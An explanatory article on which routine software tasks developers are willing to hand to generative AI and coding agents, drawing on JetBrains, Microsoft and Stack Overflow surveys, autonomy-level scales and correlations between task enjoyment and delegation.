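# Which routine tasks software developers are happy to hand to generative AI, and why

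## What are the routine tasks of software work, and what does it mean to hand one to AI?

Software development is the work of designing, writing, checking and maintaining computer programs. Since about 2021, many developers have had access to generative AI, which produces code or prose on request. When researchers ask developers which parts of the job they would like AI to take over, they often name writing tests and documentation. They are more reluctant to hand over mentoring colleagues, designing systems and whatever they regard as their own craft, which for some includes writing code.

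### The work around the code

Developers spend roughly one-tenth of their working day writing new code, according to earlier studies cited in *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026). *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists sixteen activities, based on interviews with twelve people, that range from coding and system design to mentoring newcomers and answering customer-support tickets.

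Some of the sixteen tasks need explaining. Debugging means finding out why a program doesn't work correctly and fixing it. Refactoring means reorganising code that already works so that the next person can change it more easily. Setting up an environment means installing the right versions of everything a program depends on, so that it runs on the developer's own machine. Code review means examining a colleague's proposed change to shared code, called a pull request, before accepting it. In *Reel Life vs. Real Life* (2021), a study of videos developers make about their own working days, one developer describes it as looking for "any mistakes and errors that happen in the code". The same videos show people starting the day by sorting their to-do lists or updating project-tracking software such as Jira. They also show many meetings, some scheduled and some that begin when a colleague stops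 by the desk.

Developers use the word "toil" for repetitive work that keeps systems running and brings little creative reward. Environment setup is almost all toil. Tests, documentation and reviews are only partly toil. They are routine because they come up constantly, but doing them well can take as much thought as writing the original code.

### One function, its test and its texts

Suppose an online shop needs to take a percentage off a price. In the programming language Python a developer might write:

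```python
def discount(price, percent):
    """Return price reduced by percent (0 to 100)."""
    return price - price * percent / 100
```

The first line names the function and its two inputs. The line in triple quotation marks is a docstring, a short description of a piece of code that sits inside the code itself; it has no effect on the result. The last line does the arithmetic, so `discount(200, 10)` gives 180. A second short program checks the first:

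```python
def test_discount():
    assert discount(200, 10) == 180
```

This is a unit test, which runs one piece of code and checks that it returns the expected result. A large project has thousands of them, and developers rerun them after each change, so a colleague who breaks `discount` next month finds out quickly. Other tests cover more of the software. An integration test would check that `discount` works with the shop's price database. An end-to-end test would go through the whole shop as a customer does, putting a coat in the basket, entering a voucher code and checking that the total on the screen is right.

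When the developer saves the new function to the project's history, the change needs a commit message, a line or two on what changed, such as "Add discount() for percentage vouchers". Researchers class docstrings and commit messages as natural-language artefacts, the texts that accompany code. Comments are notes beside particular lines, usually about why the code does something odd. A README is a project's front page, with instructions for installing and using it. A pull request description explains and justifies a change to the people who will review it. Surveys seldom separate all these. The list that Kumar and colleagues used has one entry for tests and one for documentation, so under documentation one respondent may have had a docstring in mind and another a forty-page manual.

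Even this toy function leaves something undecided. `discount(200, 150)` returns −100, a negative price. The docstring gives the range as 0 to 100, but the code doesn't enforce it. Whoever writes the next test has to decide what should happen at 150 percent, because they can't determine that from the code.

### From completion to agents

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) dates the stages in which AI entered this work. Code completion came first, with Deep TabNine (July 2019) and GitHub Copilot (June 2021). As the developer types, the tool proposes the next line or a whole function, which the developer can accept, adapt or ignore. Someone who had typed the first line of `discount` might see the last line appear in grey. Chat assistants followed with ChatGPT in November 2022. The developer could now paste `discount` into a chat window, ask for a unit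 test and copy the answer back into the project. Both kinds of tool are AI assistants, which suggest or draft code that the developer then puts in place and runs.

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools to change files and run programs itself. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) distinguishes agents from assistants by this access to tools. The editor selects in advance the surrounding code that an assistant will work from, whereas an agent can search the project and open whatever files it needs. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes how an agent can then keep editing the code until it compiles and the tests pass. If a developer tells an agent in one sentence to make `discount` reject percentages above 100, the agent will find the function, write a test for the new rule, change the code, run the project's other tests and open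 a pull request with a description.

The first agents were poor at this. In 2023, AutoGPT and its contemporaries could write files and try again, but the best model of that year solved only 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Later tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex changed the developer's role from driver to reviewer, in the terms of *Agentic Education* (2026). *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites a count of over 456,000 pull requests produced by five leading agents in six months. Products have also changed while keeping their names. Copilot offered only inline completion at its release in 2021, according to *Programming by Chat* (2026), and now has an agent mode, so a developer who answered "I use Copilot" in a 2022 survey may have worked quite differently from one who gives the same answer today.

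By late 2026, AI agents can finish long pieces of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* with a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert hours, that a model is likely to complete half the time. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from METR's November update that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In June, *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) showed AI rebuilding entire programs without access to the original source code.

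METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, but everyday assignments are messier, and people still often step in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its researchers' agents completed involved at least one human intervention. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finish alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with estimated rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a model to its users. Agents are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR had models design evaluations for its own research, Faisal reports, its staff found none of them good enough to use.

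### Disliking, wanting, using, allowing

Handing a task to AI, or delegating it, means letting an AI system produce the work, whether or not a person checks it. This goes further than asking for advice. Delegation is also easy to confuse with several related ideas, and many imprecise claims about what developers want from AI come from that confusion.

Suppose Ana maintains `discount` and finds writing tests tedious. Disliking the task doesn't mean she wants AI involved. She might still write the tests by hand, because the tedium makes her stop and think about cases like a 150 percent discount. She might want AI to list cases she has overlooked, then write the tests herself. Or she might want to hand the task over and have AI write the test file. Whether she actually uses AI for it is a separate matter, since her employer may forbid the tool or expect her to use it whatever she thinks. Even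 if an agent writes all her tests every day, she may insist on reading each one before it enters the shared code. Letting AI finish without approval is the largest of these five steps, and people who are happy to take the others often don't take it. One developer at Microsoft would be "happy for AI to take over code review if it's capable", but still required human review afterwards.

That remark comes from *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes wanting AI support from granting AI autonomy. Surveys measure different items on this list, and results for one item do not apply to another.

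Kumar and colleagues surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in June and July 2024. They measured use by asking how often people used AI for each activity. In an open question, they asked which tasks people would like to automate, which is close to asking which ones they want to hand over. They also asked what share of an ideal week each activity should fill. The answers don't necessarily show how much people like an activity, because a person can want less of it merely because there is too much of it at the moment.

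*To Copilot and Beyond* is based on a July 2025 survey of 860 Microsoft developers. Its central question was where they wanted AI "to play the biggest role", which could mean anything from adviser to replacement. Choudhuri and colleagues say that they report stated preferences and do not predict adoption. The survey also asked developers how much they identified with each task, which is closer to asking whether they liked it.

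*You Shall Not Pass!* examines the last item, how much authority developers would give up. The researchers inferred this from what developers wrote about where they did and did not want AI, rather than asking for a number. Three language models sorted each answer by a fixed set of rules, and the majority label stood. Two researchers re-coded the answers of 67 participants and agreed closely with the models, so the sorting looks sound. But the answers are a few lines of free text about the next one to three years, and nobody observed what these developers let their tools do. Both papers report 8,000 invitations, 1,193 replies and identical exclusions, down to the 24 people with no AI experience, so the 448 developers in *You Shall Not Pass!* are evidently a subset of the 860 in the other paper. Agreement between the two papers is therefore not independent confirmation.

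### Five levels of autonomy

For the sorting, Choudhuri and colleagues used a scale that goes back to the automation researchers Endsley and Kiris. It orders arrangements by who decides and who acts.

| Level | Who decides | Who does the work | Tests for `discount` |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | The person | The person | Ana writes them without AI |
| L2 | The person | The person, with AI suggestions | AI proposes cases to test; Ana writes the tests |
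| L3 | The person, who must approve | AI | AI writes the tests; they take effect once Ana signs off |
| L4 | AI, unless the person vetoes | AI | AI writes and adds the tests; Ana can take them out again |
| L5 | AI | AI | AI writes and adds the tests, and Ana is not involved |

Handing a task to AI begins at L3, where AI stops advising and starts producing work. *You Shall Not Pass!* calls the step from L2 to L3 the action boundary. The decision-making boundary is between L3 and L4, where the person's sign-off becomes optional. Most developers in the survey stopped before that boundary.

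In practice, the boundary between L3 and the levels above it is blurry. Many agents let users choose whether to confirm each file edit or command, so the same agent can work at L3 for one user and at L4 for another. Approval can also become a formality. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for accepting AI-written code without reading the changes. A vibe coder who clicks "accept" is nominally at L3 but is effectively working close to L5.

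The levels describe how much authority an agent has, not how skilled it is. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) separates autonomy, the degree to which an agent acts without its user, from capability, how well it does on benchmarks. An agent that could finish a week's work unaided is still at L2 if Ana only asks it for suggestions.

Other five-step scales use the same labels with different meanings. One, based on the car industry's levels of driving automation, runs from a system that can do a single automated task to one that does everything unsupervised, so it partly grades capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names its levels after the user's role. At L4 the user is an "approver", whom the agent consults when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission. At L5 the user is an "observer" with an emergency off switch. A user who gives approvals is therefore at L4 on this scale,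 while required approval marks L3 on the Endsley and Kiris scale.

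## Which tasks do developers most want to hand over?

The most detailed figures come from JetBrains Research, part of a company that makes code editors and sells its own AI assistant. In *Using AI-Based Coding Assistants in Practice*, Sergeyuk, Golubev and colleagues (2024) asked 481 programmers how willing they would be to delegate five broad kinds of work. The programmers were most willing to delegate writing tests, closely followed by natural-language artefacts, and least willing to delegate implementing new features. Other researchers worded similar questions differently and got rankings that differ in places, so the wording matters as much as the percentages.

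### How the JetBrains survey worked

The five activities were implementing new features, writing tests, bug triage, refactoring and writing natural-language artefacts. Bug triage included everything from reproducing a reported fault to fixing it. Respondents rated each activity on three five-point scales: from unpleasant to enjoyable, from difficult to easy, and from "would do it myself" to "would delegate to an AI assistant". They then ticked the steps of the activity in which they already used AI and explained in their own words what kept them from using it in the others.

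Over three weeks, 780 people responded and 547 finished. The median respondent took 11 minutes. The researchers dropped 66 people who took half an hour or more, because very slow answers tend to be less reliable, which left 481. They came from 71 countries, and 48.9% had more than ten years of professional experience. All but five of the 547 came from a JetBrains mailing list of people who have agreed to be contacted for research, so the sample wasn't random. People who join a toolmaker's list probably like trying new tools more than the average developer does.

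How respondents understood "AI assistant" also matters. Of them, 84.2% used at least one AI tool occasionally or regularly, most often ChatGPT (72.1%) or GitHub Copilot (37.9%), so most were probably thinking of a chat window or autocompletion, and few of an agent.

In the table, each rating column gives the share of respondents who chose one of the two points nearest the named end of the scale. The last column gives the share who used AI in at least one step of the activity.

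| Activity | Enjoyable | Easy | Would delegate | Uses AI in some step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | 30% | 46% | 70% | 75.3% |
| Natural-language artefacts | 26% | 49% | 66% | 74.0% |
| Refactoring | 64% | 55% | 49% | 74.8% |
| Bug triage | 36% | 35% | 46% | 65.5% |
| New features | 86% | 58% | 27% | 87.3% |

Developers were most willing to hand over tests and natural-language artefacts, and many disliked working on them. Some 46% called writing tests unpleasant, and 43% said the same of natural-language artefacts. Tests rank first when the fairly willing and very willing are counted together, but more developers were very willing to hand over natural-language artefacts (47%) than tests (39%).

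For new features, 48% leaned towards doing the work themselves and a quarter were neutral. Nearly two-thirds of respondents enjoyed refactoring, but about half would delegate it, so enjoying a kind of work doesn't always make people want to keep it. Respondents were divided on bug triage, which 36% found enjoyable and 32% unpleasant, while 46% would delegate it and 34% would keep it.

Difficulty explains little about which tasks developers want to hand over. Respondents rated work on new features easy more often than any other activity, but it was the work they most wanted to keep. Dislike seems to explain more, although within any one activity, a person's dislike was at best modestly correlated with their willingness to delegate (−0.32 for natural-language artefacts, and weaker for the rest).

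### What they already used AI for

Generating tests was the most common use of AI in the survey, at 60.7%. Within the same activity, 54.7% used AI to generate test data (sample inputs and expected outputs), 44.5% to improve existing tests and 32.0% to find code that no test covers. Among the natural-language artefacts, 51.1% used it for comments, 51.1% for docstrings, 40.3% for longer documents such as READMEs and 38.7% for commit messages. All of these figures are lower than the 70% and 66% who said they would delegate, so in 2024 more developers were willing to hand over these tasks than actually did.

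Developers least wanted to delegate writing new features, yet this was also the activity where the largest share, 87.3%, used AI for something. Sergeyuk and colleagues suggest that developers take "delegate" to mean handing over the whole activity, whereas in practice they use AI for parts of it. The figures for the separate steps fit that reading. More than half used AI to generate new code (57.4%), brainstorm (57.0%) or learn how an unfamiliar library works (50.3%), but only 25.8% let it insert the code into the project and 20.0% let it find where the code should go. A developer writing the `discount` function from the shop example might ask ChatGPT how to handle currency rounding, copy three lines of the answer, and still reasonably feel that the feature was their own work.

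Two other things probably raise the 87.3% figure. Nearly every developer builds features, while some respondents said they did no testing and so couldn't use AI for it. The figure also includes anyone who ticked "Other", which 7.1% did for new features and no more than 1.5% did for any other activity. Even if none of those people used AI, new features would still come first, at about 80%.

Across the activities, developers were more willing to let AI produce something than to let it change the project. For bug triage, 42.4% had it write a possible fix and 27.9% had it apply one. For refactoring, the figures were 56.1% and 38.7%. Developers who copied the result over by hand at least saw it before it went in, but agents can now make the change without that step.

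### Why they held back

The open questions drew 1,764 answers. Two of the researchers independently coded the 1,559 usable ones, settled their disagreements and arrived at twenty themes. The percentages below are shares of answers, so respondents who gave more answers count for more.

The most common reason for not using AI was seeing no need for it (22.5%). Some people had never tried it for the step in question, and others already had a tool that worked. Next came inaccurate output (17.7%), lack of trust and a wish to stay in control (15.7%), and the assistant's poor grasp of the whole project or of what the business wanted (14.4%). Others didn't know enough about what the tools could do (10.2%), or wanted to do the work themselves or learn from it (7.3%). Company rules accounted for only 3.6%. Security accounted for 2.3%, surprisingly, since 40% of the group doubted that AI could write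 secure code. Perhaps they expected to catch the problems themselves.

Developers can be willing in principle to delegate a task to AI and still never do it. Tests and natural-language artefacts were the two activities they most wanted to delegate, yet "no need" made up 32.1% of the reasons for not using AI on tests and 29% of those for natural-language artefacts, well above its overall share. Some respondents already had programs that reported which lines of code no test had run, and many had never tried AI on a text as long as a README.

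Respondents who did complain about AI's tests called them rudimentary or useless; one thought the tool "suitable for elementary tests only". Complaints about texts were mostly about style, and in 9.5% of answers respondents found the output bloated, unnatural or out of keeping with the project. For new features, inaccuracy came up in 28.4% of answers, and in 11.3% respondents said that prompting and correcting the assistant took longer than writing the code. Refactoring is supposed to leave a program's behaviour unchanged, and there respondents notably wanted to keep control (21.9%) or do the work themselves (10.4%), since some people use refactoring to get to know the code.

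The objection that AI can't see all the relevant code is much weaker now that agents can open any file in a project. The objection that AI doesn't know what the business wants has weakened less, because much of that knowledge was never in the project's files. Better models may not change anything for developers who enjoy refactoring or want to learn from it.

Sergeyuk and colleagues also asked whether people would consider using AI in the steps they had left blank if the drawbacks they had described went away. The share who said they would was 71% for tests, 72% for natural-language artefacts and above 60% for each of the other three activities. The differences between activities were much smaller than before, which suggests that faults in the tools produced part of the original ranking. But "consider using" is a much weaker commitment than "delegate", which may explain some of the narrowing.

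### Different questions, different rankings

JetBrains first included targeted questions about AI in its yearly survey of developers in 2023, and more than 17,000 people answered them. One question asked how likely they would be to delegate various activities in an ideal world where the AI performed like a human. *Software Developers on AI* reports that developers were readier to hand over comments and documentation, tests, and the search for pieces of code in a project. They preferred to keep writing and understanding code, even though almost 80% put writing code among their most time-consuming activities and half named understanding it, which suggests that saving time was not their only concern.

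The question assumed an AI as good as a person, so poor output can't be the whole reason for developers' reluctance. That seems to conflict with the later finding that most people would consider using AI for anything once its faults were gone. The two findings are probably compatible because using AI is different from handing work over to it. A developer may welcome a faultless assistant on a new feature and still not want to hand the feature over.

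Asking what developers want AI to "help" with gives a different result again. In *Toward Effective AI Support for Developers* (2024), Khemka and Houck reported on a survey of US staff in Microsoft's cloud and AI division, run from 4 to 14 April 2023, less than half a year after ChatGPT appeared. They invited 3,000 people at random and received 791 responses, then excluded 54 from team leads and programme managers. They asked which aspects of the job people would "most like to see AI tools help with". Respondents could pick up to three of seventeen options, shown in random order, though the printed list has eighteen.

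Tests led again, with 44%, followed by analysing code for defects, vulnerabilities or possible optimisations (42%) and documentation (37%). Finding the root cause of bugs and incidents had 31%, and writing or refactoring code had 25%. The 44% for tests isn't comparable with JetBrains' 70%, because JetBrains' respondents rated five activities one at a time and could be willing to delegate all of them, whereas respondents here could pick at most three.

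If people had used all three picks and chosen at random, each option would have received about 17%. Help with writing code received 25%, so developers picked it more often than chance, although in other surveys writing code is the work they most want to keep. Some of them wanted AI to write repetitive lines or save them from looking up an unfamiliar library. Khemka and Houck also combined writing and refactoring code in one option, but the JetBrains figures show that developers feel differently about the two.

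Code analysis, in second place, wasn't among the five activities in the JetBrains survey. Delegation is also an odd word for it, since developers have never had much chance to inspect every line for every known vulnerability. One respondent wanted AI to check code before colleagues reviewed it, which adds a check without taking work from anyone. A ranking of where developers want help will therefore include extra work they want done as well as existing work they want to hand over.

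Khemka and Houck go beyond their data when they write in their summary that 96% of developers expected AI to relieve the tedium of routine tasks such as tests and documentation. The 96% is the share who chose at least one core development activity, a category that covers much more than tests and documentation. That share would presumably include someone who wanted help only with finding bugs, so the figures for individual tasks are safer to quote.

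Experience made little difference to what developers wanted from AI, except for wishes that suit newcomers. Veterans were about as likely as new hires to pick tests, but almost 20% of new hires wanted AI to evaluate their performance and show them where they could improve, compared with 4–5% of everyone else.

The ranking also changes when writing code is split into finer categories. *The State of Developer Ecosystem 2025* (JetBrains, 2025) reports on a yearly survey, which ran from April to June 2025 and had 24,534 respondents. Developers were most likely to delegate writing boilerplate, the repetitive code that takes little thought, such as the lines that open a database connection. Next came searching the internet for development information, converting code from one programming language to another, writing comments or documentation, and summarising recent code changes. Developers preferred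 to stay in charge of debugging and designing the application's logic.

Building a new feature, which came last in the 2024 survey, nearly always includes writing boilerplate, which came first in 2025, so the two results can both be right. A developer adding voucher codes to an online shop might gladly leave the database boilerplate to AI but still want to decide what happens when a customer enters two codes at once.

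Tests are missing from the 2025 top five, but that doesn't necessarily mean developers had come to like writing them. The list was longer and more finely divided, which gave people more chores to choose from, and JetBrains' summary ranks them without percentages, so tests may have narrowly missed fifth place. Documentation fared better, with comments and documentation in fourth place and summaries of changes, which are similar to commit messages, in fifth.

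### The rest of the unwanted work

Closed lists also miss chores that nobody thought to include. When Kumar and colleagues asked their Microsoft respondents in 2024 an open question about what they would like to automate, documentation got 82 mentions, environment setup 66 and tests 60. Environment setup was not among JetBrains Research's five activities or on Khemka and Houck's list.

Khemka and Houck did offer many administrative options, including compliance (finding and meeting the rules that software must satisfy), acquiring permissions, prioritising tasks, and tracking work items (the entries in a team's to-do list). In their survey, 37% of respondents picked at least one option intended to reduce bureaucratic toil, such as handling email or tracking work items. Documentation, a single option, also reached 37%, so administrative chores matter to many developers but no single one seems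 to rival tests or documentation. The limit of three picks also works against these chores, because someone annoyed by permissions for ten minutes a day may well pick tests instead, which take far longer.

Ranking tasks by frustration gives yet another order. *Tell us what you really, really… do not want to spend time* reports an October 2025 poll in which Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked more than 800 developers to rate their tasks for time and frustration on scales from 0 to 100. Writing code for new features was the least frustrating task, though it and work on existing code took the most time. The more frustrating tasks included deploying finished software to the machines customers use, learning an unfamiliar codebase, and preparing documentation or presentations for colleagues.

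Developers are reluctant to hand deployment to AI even though it frustrates them. Stack Overflow found that 79% did not plan to use AI for it, the highest figure for any task. Atlassian's *How AI Is Changing Developer Workflows* cites similar results from Stack Overflow's larger 2025 survey, where 76% had no plans to use AI for deployment and monitoring and 69% had none for project planning. Atlassian, which sells project-tracking software, concludes that developers are slowest to trust AI with the tasks that carry the most responsibility. That fits deployment well, since a bad deployment can take a site offline, which usually does more harm than a bad docstring.

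Many developers also had no plans to use AI for documentation. In Stack Overflow's article, 39% did not plan to use it to document code and 40% did not plan to use it for other documentation. Stack Overflow suggests that the work may be too irregular to be worth automating, as only 30% of the developers who answered documented code daily. Many JetBrains respondents likewise saw no need for AI in their writing. The 66% who said they would delegate such work therefore looks like an upper limit on how many actually would, at least with the tools of that time.

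### What has changed since 2024

The surveys of 2023 and 2024 are early measurements. In Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of developers using AI tools rises from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. If Microsoft's staff resembled other developers, many of the people who told Khemka and Houck what they wanted had hardly used the technology, and their answers reflect hopes more than experience. The tools have also changed quickly. JetBrains (2026) found that the share of developers using the coding agent Codex rose from 3% in January 2026 to 16% by the middle of the year.

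The biggest change is in the work developers said they would keep. Between May and July 2026, JetBrains asked more than 15,000 professional developers how much of the code they had produced for work in the previous month came entirely from agents. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports an average of about 47%. Roughly 38% was written with some AI assistance and 27% by hand. (The three add up to more than 100% because developers chose from ranges such as 21–40%, and JetBrains used the midpoints.) One in five developers wrote no code without AI.

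The 47% is a share of code, so it can't be compared directly with the 27% of developers who in 2024 would have delegated new features. It also reflects what happened at work, where employers may have had a say, rather than what developers wanted. Some of that code must be tests, which developers were always glad to hand over. But tests and boilerplate are unlikely to make up nearly half of everything developers produce. Many developers evidently now let agents write code they would once have kept for themselves, whether or not they like it.

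Developers also vary widely around the average. JetBrains sorted them into three groups by how they write code. About 31% were "agentic coders", whose agents wrote 84% of their code on average. Another 47% mixed agents, AI assistance and writing by hand. The remaining 23% still wrote about three-quarters of their code by hand. Experience now matters more than it did at Microsoft in 2023. About a quarter of senior developers had agents write more than 80% of their code, and juniors were less likely to do so. Seniors may be better able to tell whether the result is right, have more design work to turn to, or be tired of writing code.

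Ease of checking matters to developers in general. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, 16% trusted it only for low-risk work, and 7% trusted it with important work decisions. A one-line docstring is easy to verify, but a suite of two hundred tests may not be, since someone has to read the tests to know whether they check the right things.

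Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) lists generating code in areas the developer already knows (67%) and debugging (61%) as the main uses of AI. Only 20% used it for deploying, operating or troubleshooting live systems. In JetBrains' 2025 survey, developers wanted to keep debugging for themselves, along with writing code that involved the application's logic. In 2023, one of Khemka and Houck's respondents worried that if AI could write, debug and document code, people might be left with only on-call work, the shifts spent waiting for a live service to break. This developer enjoyed that part of the job least.

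## Do developers hand tasks over because they dislike them?

Dislike is part of the reason. Developers tend to hand over the kinds of work that many of them dislike, but whether a particular developer dislikes a task is a poor predictor of whether they will give it to AI. It also matters whether AI seems to save time and whether its work is easy to check. These reasons often apply to the same tasks, so they are hard to tell apart.

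### A clear ranking, weak correlations

In the JetBrains survey, Sergeyuk and colleagues compared how much each person enjoyed an activity with how willing that person was to delegate it. They used Spearman's correlation, which converts answers to ranks and measures how closely the two sets of ranks agree. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. A negative value here means that people who enjoyed an activity less tended to be more willing to delegate it.

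| Activity | Enjoyment and willingness to delegate | Ease and willingness to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-language artefacts | −0.32 | 0.01 |
| Writing tests | −0.24 | −0.08 |
| Bug triage | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Refactoring | −0.14 | 0.09 |
| New features | −0.04 | 0.12 |

Developers tend to be more willing to delegate tasks they enjoy less, but the correlations are small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here is about a tenth for natural-language artefacts, about 6% for tests, and practically nothing for new features. If we paired developers who loathe writing docstrings with colleagues who quite like it, the one who loathes it would be more willing to delegate it in roughly six out of ten pairs.

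How hard developers find an activity matters even less, and difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason they delegate work. Most of the correlations between ease and willingness to delegate are too small to distinguish from chance. The largest, for new features, is positive, so developers who find features easy are, if anything, slightly more willing to delegate them.

Yet the activities that fewer people enjoyed were generally the ones that more people would delegate. Across the five activities, the share who enjoyed each one and the share who would delegate it correlate at about −0.88. This correlation is based on only five points, but it is far stronger than anything in the table.

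Both results can be true because each of the five points is an average over hundreds of people, which hides the differences between them. If everyone on Ana's team were more willing to delegate tests than features because tests are easier to describe to an AI, the team would rank tests well above features, even though liking or disliking tests made no difference to anyone's answer. So the ranking alone can't show that developers delegate tasks because they dislike them. Tests and docstrings differ from new features in other ways too, most obviously in that they check or describe existing code, which gives the AI something to work from.

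The weak correlations probably understate the effect of dislike. Hardly any respondents disliked working on new features, so there were few to compare with those who enjoyed it. A single answer on a five-point scale is also a crude measure of how someone feels. And a developer who hates writing tests will still write them if AI seems likely to get them wrong. Among the 15.8% of respondents who didn't regularly or occasionally use any AI tool, 45% disagreed that AI assistants can provide accurate code.

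Some people are also more willing than others to hand over any kind of work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while average differences between activities accounted for only 2.1%. The remaining 70% would include both personal likes and dislikes for particular activities and measurement error, which the survey can't separate.

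### What developers think of the work they would give away

The July 2025 survey of 860 Microsoft developers went further into what people thought of their tasks. Its main results are in a paper by Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025), *AI Where It Matters*. They started from cognitive appraisal theory, a psychological account of how people's judgments about a situation shape what they do about it, and asked for four judgments:

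- Value: how much the task matters to the project, to other people or to the developer's own goals.
- Identity: how well it fits the developer's interests, expertise and professional self-image.
- Accountability: how responsible the developer feels for the outcome.
- Demand: how much mental effort it takes.

The survey covered twenty tasks in five groups. Respondents picked the two or three groups closest to their current work and rated each task in them. To keep the survey short, the researchers adapted longer questionnaires into a single five-point question for each judgment. Respondents also rated how open they were to AI support on each task and how often they already used AI for it.

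Developers can identify with a task without liking it. Someone can take pride in fixing bugs and still dread the next one. A low identification score can also mean indifference, so it is weaker evidence of dislike than a rating at the "unpleasant" end of the JetBrains scale.

Choudhuri and colleagues then fitted a regression to 10,449 ratings, about twelve per developer. The regression estimates how much each judgment contributes when the others stay constant, and it accounts for the same person rating many tasks. The numbers below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread. For example, −0.09 means that a developer who identifies with a task one standard deviation more than average is 0.09 standard deviations less open to AI support on it.

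| Judgment | Openness to AI support | Current use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| Identity | −0.09 | +0.15 |
| Accountability | +0.07 | +0.18 |
| Demand | +0.12 | +0.09 |

Of the four judgments, only identity makes developers less open to AI. That fits the idea that people guard work they like, but the effect is slight, about half the size of the effect of experience with AI tools (+0.19). The paper labels the effect of identity "medium", though its effect size of 0.15 is below 0.2, the conventional value for a small effect on this measure.

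Developers who identified with a task used AI for it more. Choudhuri and colleagues attribute this to developers using AI to learn, explore and improve in work they care about, while keeping ownership of the result. One respondent wanted AI to concentrate on "making ME better at my job". Another didn't want it writing code at all, because "That's the part I enjoy and is the core of my work". Both respondents could have given coding the highest score for identity.

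So liking a task has more to do with keeping control of it than with avoiding AI. Another analysis of the survey, *You Shall Not Pass!*, supports this. It found that identity was the only one of the four judgments to predict the overall level of authority developers would give up (−0.13).

### Disliked but important

The differences for individual tasks are larger than the regression might suggest. The table shows the share of developers who agreed that each description fits the task.

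| Task | Valuable | Part of their identity | Accountable for it | Demanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 98.0% | 97.0% | 94.9% | 77.1% |
| Testing | 96.9% | 59.0% | 84.4% | 86.8% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 31.4% | 68.8% | 79.3% |
| Stakeholder communication | 80.5% | 35.0% | 61.9% | 67.8% |
| Mentoring and onboarding | 68.8% | 70.0% | 62.2% | 67.1% |

Documentation has the lowest identity score of the twenty tasks, but 85.4% of developers consider it valuable. Testing is almost as widely valued as coding, though far fewer developers see it as part of who they are. A developer can find a task tiresome and still think it has to be done well. Mentoring and building AI features into products (67.4%) were the tasks that the fewest developers valued, yet they were among those developers preferred to do themselves. Some enjoyed the craft of AI work, and one said that "Mentoring teaches the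 mentor as well".

More of Microsoft's respondents called testing and documentation demanding than called coding demanding, and they were more open to AI for demanding tasks. JetBrains found that difficulty hardly matters, perhaps because it asked about willingness to delegate, while Microsoft asked about openness to support. Effort is also different from difficulty, since updating forty pages of documentation can be exhausting without being hard.

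Stakeholder communication, which means keeping clients and other interested parties informed, doesn't fit well with the idea that developers hand over tasks because they dislike them. Only 35.0% identified with it, the second-lowest share, but there was little demand for AI to take it over. Respondents were happy to have AI draft updates and summarise meetings, but the contact itself called for "empathy, trust-building, and nuanced understanding of human dynamics", as one of them put it. Customer support also had a low share (40.6%), and respondents had similar reservations about handing it over. Being unattached to a task isn't enough to make people hand it over if they think AI would do it badly or that a person ought to do it.

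Almost everyone identified with coding, yet it was also one of the tasks for which developers already used AI heavily and wanted better tools. This is probably because "coding", like building a new feature in the JetBrains survey, includes boilerplate as well as the interesting problem. One respondent wanted AI to produce boilerplate, configuration files and test cases "which I know how to write, but I don't want to write". Another asked it to "Leave me to do the fun" parts. A single rating for a whole task doesn't show which parts developers want to hand over.

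*AI Where It Matters*, *To Copilot and Beyond* and *You Shall Not Pass!* all use the same survey, so their agreement counts as one piece of evidence. The JetBrains survey questioned a separate sample, which makes it a better check, and it also found a weak link in the expected direction.

For a later paper, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) invited 4,000 Microsoft developers to a follow-up in August 2026 and analysed 331 answers. But they asked what AI now lets people do that they couldn't do before, so the answers don't test whether identity still makes developers hold on to a task.

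### Time, checking and credit

Developers cite speed more often than tedium as a reason for using agents. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 80.3% used agents to finish tasks faster and 63.5% to offload tedious or repetitive work. Half (50.2%) hoped agents would make development less mentally demanding. Respondents could give several reasons, and these overlap, since dull work feels longer. The survey recruited agent users through social media, referrals and the paid survey platform Prolific, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

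The same people worked without an agent when it would be faster or easier to do the task themselves (59%), when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill (51%), or when correcting the agent would take more effort than the task (38%). The first and third reasons are about time and effort. The second is closer to identity, although a developer can want to learn something without enjoying it.

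In 2026, developers at Microsoft were asked whether AI had made anything newly possible for them. In 45% of the answers, they instead described doing familiar work faster. One wrote that they could do everything without AI but were quicker with it.

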